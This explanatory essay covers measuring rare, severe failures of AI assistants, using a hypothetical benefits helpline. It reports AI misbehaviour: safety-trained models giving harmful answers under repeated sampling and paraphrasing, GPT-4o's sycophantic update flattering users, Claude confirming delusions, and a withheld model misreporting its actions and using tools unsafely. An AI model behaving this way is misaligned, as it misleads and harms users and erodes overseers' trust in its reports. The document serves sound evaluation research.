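Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep suicidal people out of a trial of an unproven chatbot, but the resulting gap in the evidence can remain when they pool trials. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a review of chatbot trials, excludes people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders. A reader of its pooled results would learn little about the users whom a bad answer could harm most.

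A trial that recruits people with serious conditions can reveal problems that a general pilot of about the same size might miss. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for treating mental illness, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses such as medical advice. Staff may not be there to catch such problems after release.

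When a pilot leaves out a group entirely, the upper bound has to allow for the assistant failing that group every time. If the missing group accounts for one conversation in 1,000, it could add 1,000 missed deadlines a month, raising the helpline's bound from 600 to about 1,600. Extending the pilot would reduce the 600 but not the extra 1,000. To reduce the 1,000, the office has to test the missing group or have some other reason to think the assistant handles it well.

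### Failures that cluster

Small groups would matter less if failures were spread evenly over all inputs, but in several studies they are not. Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of two small models appeared earlier, also looked at which maths questions their models got wrong. They took school-level word problems and varied the names, objects and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In three cases that they highlight, a single value accounted for most of a model's failures:

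| Model | Value | Possible values | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a recipe ratio | 15 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 31 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as the area of a field | 9 | 81% |

*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of systems that inflect Japanese verbs, measures this concentration with the disparity ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. This equals r/p, the group's failure rate divided by the overall failure rate. For the three values in the table, the ratio is about 13, 25 and 7. The Japanese systems show a similar pattern. Both got about 98% of verbs right, but their errors clustered in a few uncommon classes of verb.

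The maths errors also had recognisable causes. When a question involved one cup of water, Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. The gpt-oss model repeatedly got 84 × 2/7 wrong but handled most other fractions well. Changing the person's name or the drink made little difference, so a tester who varied only those details could have asked thousands of questions without finding the problem.

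Even a tester who tried the right value might have missed the failure. A group's failure rate cannot exceed p/w, and the overall rates that Kim and colleagues report put that limit below 8% in all three cases. The models therefore correctly answered more than 92% of the questions containing the troublesome value, at least when they took a majority vote over several attempts.

These results show that a high average score can hide a concentrated fault, but not that failures cluster this tightly everywhere. The three cases are among the clearest in the study, and on one problem Gemini's failures were spread much more evenly. For nine other model-problem pairs, Kim and colleagues saw no failures, so they could not tell whether any would cluster. Majority voting also makes failures more concentrated, because it removes errors that a model makes only occasionally. A helpline claimant normally gets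 a single answer, and Kim and colleagues expect failures in single answers to be more scattered.

The models were small, and the researchers could list every value of every variable in advance, but nobody can list everything that might matter in a claimant's message. They also gave each value equal weight, whereas real users ask some questions far more often than others. The 80% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a benefits helpline, but the clustering is still a good reason to look for weak groups and, once the office has found them, to test failure-prone cases more often.

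### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described the same difficulty in medical imaging several years earlier, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They used the term "hidden stratification" for when a dataset contains important subgroups that nobody has labelled. One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model did well on those images but much worse on images of untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

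They measured the model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. This model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure matched the published result, but the model was partly detecting the drain used to treat the condition.

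The same team examined a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but nearly a third of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases, which works only for groups they think of. A reviewer can search the errors for a pattern, which is how the team found the chest drains. An algorithm can also sort cases into clusters of similar images and compare their error rates. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster showed drains. On X-rays of limbs, clustering barely separated the groups the team already knew about.

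Later work has mostly tried to reduce the dependence on labels. Hospitals can split their results by age or sex, but the feature behind a failure may not be in the records, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) both point out. Language models pose the same problem, because it is often hard to know beforehand which groups of text matter (*BehaviorBox*, 2025). *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which an algorithm chooses errors and a person checks whether they share a pattern. On several groups in a task about toxic comments, the method achieved competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels.

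When a search covers many groups, some will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) examined 41 properties of the questions in one benchmark. If the properties were independent of each other and had no connection with a model's errors, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false pattern 88% of the time. The paper's method shuffles the property labels to measure how large a difference chance can produce, then checks any larger difference on separate examples.

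The method worked when the difference in failure rates was large. In a test built around looking up codes in tables, the model failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits the size of their own, which had 115 to 160 questions. But they confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of these simulations. The difference had to be at least 36 points for them to confirm it in about 80%.

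The helpline's differences are far smaller. If the assistant fails in one of every 100 conversations with separated couples who share a tenancy, and never with anyone else, the gap in failure rates is one percentage point. The pilot will also most likely find no errors, which leaves nothing for a reviewer or an algorithm to sort. The office would have to start from a list of groups whose cases its advisers already know are difficult.

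### What a representative sample is good for

If the office tested only difficult cases, it could not say how often the assistant fails in real use. Suppose its advisers write 1,000 difficult questions and the assistant gives harmful advice on 80. If such questions make up one conversation in 1,000 and are equally difficult in real use, the office should expect 80 harmful answers a month. If they make up one in 100,000, it should expect about one a month. To estimate the number of harmful answers, the office also needs to know how common such questions are in real use.

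OpenAI's mental-health tests have the same limitation. The updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the 8% failure rate by the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania would probably overstate how often the model fails, because many of those messages will be easier than the test.

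A representative sample also works when testers don't know where the failures are. The bound of 600 missed deadlines a month holds whether the assistant fails one claimant in 10,000 at random or fails a single small group every time, as long as the 5,000 conversations are an independent random draw from real use. A set of difficult questions covers only the groups that its writers thought of. DSIT says the GOV.UK Chat team uses both approaches, combining structured human review of answers with deliberate attacks and unusual cases.

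The office can also use real traffic to measure how common a difficult group is, which takes fewer conversations than measuring how often the assistant fails. By the earlier formula, estimating a share of one in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100,000 conversations, compared with a million for a failure rate of one in 10,000. Someone still has to check whether each conversation involves the group, but doesn't have to judge whether the advice was right.

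## How randomness in a model's answers hides failures

Once the office knows which claimants are hard to advise, its testers can write prompts about them. They must then decide how many answers to collect for each prompt, because a single answer can pass by chance.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a score z for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

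P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T), summing over all tokens j

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the second token's probability falls to about one in 10,000. At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

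If the two tokens are "can" and "cannot" in a sentence about making a claim, whether the claimant gets good advice depends on which one the model draws. The rest of the answer will usually be consistent with that word.

The probability q that the model's answer to a given prompt fails was one in 100 for the separated couple with the shared tenancy. Averaging q over all the prompts in real use gives the overall failure rate p. A tester who grades a single answer learns whether that answer failed, but learns little about q unless q is close to 0 or 1.

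In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. If the public helpline runs at temperature 1, the couple's prompt will probably pass every test at temperature zero, but one in 100 such claimants will still get the wrong answer. If the office also ran the public helpline at temperature zero, any prompt whose most probable answer is wrong would fail every time.

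A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many requests a server is processing at once. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

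### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose one assistant always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while another fails on every prompt with a probability of one in 10,000. Their overall failure rates are identical. The couple's problem lies between the two, with one prompt in 100 failing one time in 100. If the office can afford to grade 30,000 answers, its chance of seeing at least one failure depends on how it divides them:

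| Test | Always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 | Fails 1 time in 100 on 1 prompt in 100 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 prompts, 30 answers each | 9.5% | 93% | 95% |
| 100 prompts, 300 answers each | 1.0% | 62% | 95% |

If a failure could happen on any prompt, repeating prompts works as well as writing new ones. But repetition can't find a failure if the test set doesn't include a prompt that triggers it. The middle column shows that even when only certain prompts are at risk, a test with some repetition is almost as likely to find the failure.

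The same division appears in the variance of the measured failure rate. With m prompts and k answers to each, it is

variance = V_between/m + V_within/(mk)

V_between is the variance of q across prompts, and V_within is the average of q(1 − q), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a fixed prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, while more answers per prompt shrink only the V_within term. The assistant that always fails on certain prompts has a V_within of zero, so repeating prompts doesn't make the estimate more precise. If the assistant is equally likely to fail on any prompt, V_between is zero and the precision depends only on the total number of answers.

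Miller recommends repeating prompts until V_within/k is small compared with V_between, after which more repeats hardly help. In the couple's case, V_within is about 100 times V_between. Measuring the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million prompts with one answer each, or about 20,000 prompts with 100 answers each. The second design requires two million answers, but far fewer prompts have to be written. The office needs at least about 9,900 prompts, however many answers it collects for each.

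Repeating questions can help more when comparing two models on ordinary accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, with one answer per problem and unpaired results, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for a standard statistical test to detect the difference. Pairing the results by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

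When a test finds no failures, repeated answers to the same prompt can be counted as separate tests only if every prompt is equally likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 prompts with 30 answers each produce no failures. If the office doesn't know how failures are spread across prompts, it has to allow for prompts that always fail, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Treating the answers as 30,000 separate tests would give a bound of 1 in 10,000, which is 30 times lower.

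### Ten thousand answers to one request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often repetition matters in practice. They put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, such as requests for help with fraud, to five openly available models trained to refuse. None of the requests used a jailbreak. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. A grading model scored every answer, and those scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

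| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B answered five of the 313 requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered one, so the two looked similar. After 10,000 answers, the gap between them was 56 percentage points. More answers also changed the ranking of models. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but no longer did after 1,000 answers per request.

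The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a q of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing a harmful answer in that many attempts, so a model could reach a high figure in the last column while refusing almost every time. The column shows how many requests have a small but nonzero q, which a single answer would almost never reveal.

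With so many answers, grading errors matter too. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through those errors alone, mark 63% of requests as having had a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes. But if false alarms were equally common for all five models, the Olmo result shows that they could account for at most 17.9% of requests, so most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would still be real.

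### The same request in other words

People rarely word the same request in the same way. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request that kept its meaning and were not designed to get around the tested model's training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The researchers then estimated q for each version, using a method that needs far fewer answers than plain repetition.

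Rewording a request often changed q by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

These are the most extreme of 25 estimates, so an average paraphrase would have less effect. The lowest values are hard to verify because 10,000 plain samples are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in eight million. The high values are easier to check, and when the researchers sampled answers to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared within fewer attempts.

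For the helpline, this weakens the earlier advice to run the couple's prompt 300 times. Suppose the assistant fails on only one wording in ten, and gets that wording wrong one time in ten. The average failure rate over all wordings is still one in 100. Three hundred answers to a single wording have a 10% chance of revealing the failure, because the tester has probably picked a wording the assistant always handles correctly. Ten answers to each of 30 wordings have an 87% chance, and one answer to each of 300 wordings has a 95% chance.

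*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's results into the parts due to a question's difficulty, its wording, and differences between runs. An office that only repeats identical prompts measures the differences between runs and may mistake them for the total variation.

### Repeating a safety benchmark

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026), an independent researcher, ran prompts from a standard safety benchmark repeatedly. The method, APST, borrows from engineers who stress electronic parts to make hidden faults appear sooner. The study gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. A shallow test collected three answers to each prompt at temperature zero, and a deeper one collected 100.

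On the shallow test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. On the deeper test, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's were failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can make models with quite different failure rates look alike.

Collecting more answers per prompt cannot by itself explain that gap, because it makes the estimated failure rate steadier without changing its average. On the benchmark's scoring scale, the answers from the deeper test score about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the shallow scores. The two tests probably also differed in how answers were graded.

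These failure rates depend heavily on the definition of failure. APST counted incoherent text as a failure, along with any reply to a harmful request that did not explicitly refuse. If only harmful answers count, the rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, and the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to 4.2.

In APST's tests, all four models had fewer prompts with a perfect record after 100 answers than after three. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, so temperature zero is not always the safest setting.

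Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is useful guidance for failure rates of several per cent. But when q is one in 10,000, 50 answers have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure, so the estimate would almost always stabilize at zero.

### Failures that build up over many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching records or editing files, and choosing the next one from the results. Suppose the office lets its assistant fill in and submit applications, which takes 200 steps, and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a severe failure. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is

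1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 2%

At that rate, 150 complete runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure, since they contain 30,000 steps. For only one run in 10,000 to fail, the office would need a failure rate of about one in two million per step.

Recent studies of agents contradict the assumption that steps fail independently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs where every step was labeled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a smaller effect in models' written reasoning, where the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

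Some of this clustering may come from the difficulty of the tasks. An agent makes many mistakes on a hard task even if none causes the next, just as a model fails repeatedly on a difficult prompt. But earlier mistakes also appear to cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled cases in which an agent's earlier errors led it to repeat them, but cautions that judging which steps are correct is partly subjective.

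How clustering affects the 2% depends on how the office obtained its figure of one in 10,000. If the figure is an average over all steps, clustering lowers the share of runs that fail to below 2%. For example, if a failed step is followed by another half the time, failures come in clumps of two on average, and only about 1% of runs contain any. If the figure is the chance that a step fails when nothing has failed yet, the 2% is exact, however strongly later failures depend on earlier ones.

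The figure can also be far too low. Testers who check steps one at a time usually start each from a correct position, but a real run may already contain a small mistake. If such a mistake makes a severe failure 11 times as likely at every later step, and the agent makes one halfway through, the chance of a severe failure over the 200 steps is about 11%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the ratio for ordinary errors also applies to severe ones, but it is a reason to test whole runs.

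Small mistakes tend to come early and go uncorrected in runs that fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs, no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failed runs, it does not measure how often agents catch such errors and recover.

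### Giving an agent the same task again

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently because early differences can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They tested every combination of three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, running each combination on the full benchmark ten times. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

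One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the five-attempt figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The chance of success therefore varied between prompts, with some tasks reliably easy for the agent and others nearly impossible. The agent solved about 37% of tasks on some attempts but not others, and testers cannot tell from a single run which successes came from this group.

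Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each on the same tasks five times. One set of tasks simulated customer service work similar to what the helpline might do, including refunds and changes to bookings. Even the latest models were only modestly consistent in whether they succeeded from one run to the next, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

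An agent that fails every time is still consistent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) separates cases in which repeated attempts agree on the right answer from cases in which they agree on a wrong one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31% right all three times. It got none of another group of 18 tasks right, so a single attempt at each would have exposed the problem.

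Three or five attempts can reveal an agent that fails a third of the time, but they provide almost no information about rare failures. If all five attempts are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%, the same as for the five claimants who were advised correctly in the pilot.

### How far repeated prompts resemble ordinary use

A fair objection is that nobody sends a model the same harmful request 10,000 times, and most people never send one. Angell and colleagues partly accept this and say that future work should estimate failure rates over prompts that resemble real use. They also tested models on 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two faults, inventing facts and flattering the user. They chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of triggering either fault.

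The repeated answers can go to different people, though. Each month, 10,000 claimants bring the couple's problem to the helpline, and the assistant randomly generates a separate answer for each. Ten thousand test answers therefore simulate a month of real use for that problem, provided the testers vary the wording as claimants would.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If q is one in 1,000, about 3,000 attempts give them a 95% chance of getting it. Their chance of success depends as much on how many attempts the provider allows as on q.

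The objection does hold against using these results as rates of harm in public use. As with the advisers' difficult questions, calculating those rates requires knowing how often people send each request. The benchmark doesn't include those frequencies, so we can't estimate harm by multiplying Llama-3.1-8B's 74% or Gemma's 19.5% by a provider's traffic.

The results also may not transfer well to a benefits helpline. The five models that Angell and colleagues tested were small, did not use extended reasoning and answered single messages. They mostly failed by answering requests they had been trained to refuse, whereas the helpline assistant gives bad advice because it misapplies a rule. A claimant may also ask follow-up questions that depend on the assistant's earlier answers. To repeat such a conversation realistically, testers would need to simulate the claimant as well as sample the assistant's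 answers.

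## How average scores conceal severe failures

Most test summaries reduce thousands of results to one number, usually accuracy, which is the share of conversations without an error. A wrong opening time lowers accuracy as much as a missed benefit deadline does.

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two assistants that are both 99% accurate. Over a million conversations, each makes 10,000 errors. Assistant A only gets opening hours wrong, so 10,000 people waste a trip. Assistant B's errors all consist of telling eligible claimants not to apply, so 10,000 people miss a deadline.

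### Weighting errors by severity

To tell the two assistants apart, the office has to put a number on the harm that each outcome does. Expected harm is the average harm per conversation. It is the probability p of each outcome multiplied by its severity s, summed over all outcomes:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Two assistants could each make an error in 1% of conversations, with assistant A giving wrong opening times and assistant B causing missed deadlines. If a wrong opening time does 1 unit of harm and a missed deadline does 10,000, the expected harm per conversation is 0.01 units for A and 100 for B.

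The helpline assistant makes both kinds of error. Suppose it is also 99% accurate, and one error in 100 is severe, which gives the familiar rate of one severe failure in 10,000 conversations. Its expected harm is

0.0099 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10,000 ≈ 1.01 units

Suppose an AI system is 99% accurate, and severe failures make up 1% of its errors but cause 99% of the expected harm. The other errors are wrong opening times. Correcting all of those would raise accuracy to 99.99% but reduce expected harm by only 1%. Expected harm would fall by 99% if developers corrected only the severe failures, though accuracy would rise only to 99.01%.

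These results depend on the weights. If the office decided that a missed deadline was only 100 times as bad as a wrong opening time, severe failures would cause about half the harm.

Doctors have tried to set such weights systematically. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists and listed 4,249 actions that a physician might take, such as ordering a test. Three physicians rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from wrongly taking or omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

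Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A grader who checked only whether each statement in an answer was true would miss them. The helpline assistant could make the same kind of error by describing a benefit correctly but omitting the deadline. The figures measure the potential for harm if a physician treated the answer as complete. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

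Models with the same accuracy may also differ in how bad their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), Jason Wang, an independent researcher, gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available models and had other models rate the severity of each error on a scale of up to 4 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but near the severe end of the scale, errors became rarer more slowly for DeepSeek-V3.2. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe fell about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13-fold for Ministral-14B.

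That comparison needs caution. The grading models agreed only modestly with each other, and the ranking of models changed almost completely when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five. A simpler measure of how many errors were severe also ranked the models quite differently.

### Why the sample average is usually too low

Weighting failures by severity doesn't help if the sample contains no severe ones, and 61% of 5,000-conversation pilots contain none. Such a pilot would still record about 50 wrong opening times, so the office would calculate an average harm of 0.01 units per conversation, about a hundredth of the true figure. The usual 95% interval would run from roughly 0.007 to 0.013, so the estimate would look precise.

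If the pilot contained one severe failure, the average would be about 2 units, twice the true figure. With two, it would be about 4. Over many pilots, these estimates average out to the correct 1.01, but only because a minority that are much too high offset a majority that are much too low.

The imbalance shrinks as the test includes more severe failures. With 30,000 conversations, which contain three severe failures on average, the estimate is too low 42% of the time and too high 35% of the time. With a million conversations, the two errors are almost equally likely.

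Average harm is harder to measure when failures are rarer and more severe, even if the average stays the same. If one conversation in 100 causes 100 units of harm, the average is one unit per conversation, and a pilot of 5,000 conversations would measure it with a standard error of 0.14 units. If one conversation in 10,000 causes 10,000 units of harm, the average is still one unit, but the standard error is 1.4 units, which is larger than the average.

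After a pilot with no severe failures, the office can use the upper confidence bound on their rate to calculate how large the expected harm might be. If the bound is six failures in 10,000 conversations and each failure causes 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm from severe failures could be up to 6 units per conversation. The office could then report that it recorded 0.01 units of harm per conversation but cannot rule out about 6.

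### Measuring the tail directly

The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution of harm. One way to describe it is to report the worst score for any group of users, which the overall average would dilute. Another is to report a high quantile, known in finance as value at risk (VaR). The 99.9% quantile is the smallest amount of harm that at least 99.9% of conversations do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the conversations beyond a chosen quantile, such as the worst 0.1%. For a quantile level β, it is

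CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ VaR_u du, integrating from u = β to 1

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues for measures of tail risk because most of a model's outputs are normal, so an average may not reflect harms that appear only in the tail.

The table applies these measures to the helpline. It assumes that the pilot contains the expected number of wrong opening times and 50 conversations with separated couples who share a tenancy. Only these claimants get the severe bad advice.

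| Measure | True value | Pilot with no severe failure (61% of pilots) | Pilot with one (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Average harm | 1.01 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| Severe failure rate in the worst group | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 99.9% quantile of harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1,001 | 1 | 2,001 |

Even when the office knows the true distribution, the 99.9% quantile of harm does not reflect the severe failure. Only 0.01% of conversations end in a missed deadline, so the quantile would be one unit even if a missed deadline did a million units of harm.

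CVaR does include the missed deadlines, but the worst 0.1% of 5,000 conversations is only five conversations. In most pilots, all five would involve wrong opening times. The office could widen the tail to the worst 5%, or 250 conversations, but fewer than 5% of conversations do any harm, so CVaR would be exactly 20 times the average harm and would add no information beyond that average.

Measures of the tail's shape can need even more data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values thin out. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small model's inputs appeared to change the index for toxic answers by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller trial relied on only the 100 most toxic answers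 (5%), and a standard check of the statistical fit found no problem. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even with a large sample, an average can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. It also fueled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

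The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, tracking overall ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

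Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

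Unlike the helpline's one-in-10,000 failure, sycophancy was a broad shift in the model's ordinary behaviour, so reviewers looking for it would probably have found it in a modest number of transcripts. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

The serious consequences, by contrast, fell on few users. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people were harmed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so harm to one in a million would have affected 500 people. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) reports that throughout the time GPT-4o was available, many users adored it, while some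 conversations were linked to real-world harm.

Users may rate such conversations highly, like the wrongly advised claimant who gives the helpline assistant five stars. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, and the people who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, average approval could rise if such conversations became more common.

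After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

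### Two later decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had improved on laziness but had become worse at being honest with users and at asking for their authorisation. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports this from a Wall Street Journal article. The model sometimes misreported what it had done or used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. In a combined score, the improvement could have offset these faults.

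A month later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental-health benchmark. These averages reveal a decline, but they can't show whether the model left a little useful detail out of many answers or gave dangerous advice in a few.

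### What averages do well

Average scores work well for common errors. If one version of the assistant gets opening hours wrong in 1% of conversations and another in 2%, the office can detect the difference by testing each version on about 2,350 conversations. If the versions have severe failure rates of one and two in 10,000, the office needs 235,000 conversations for each.

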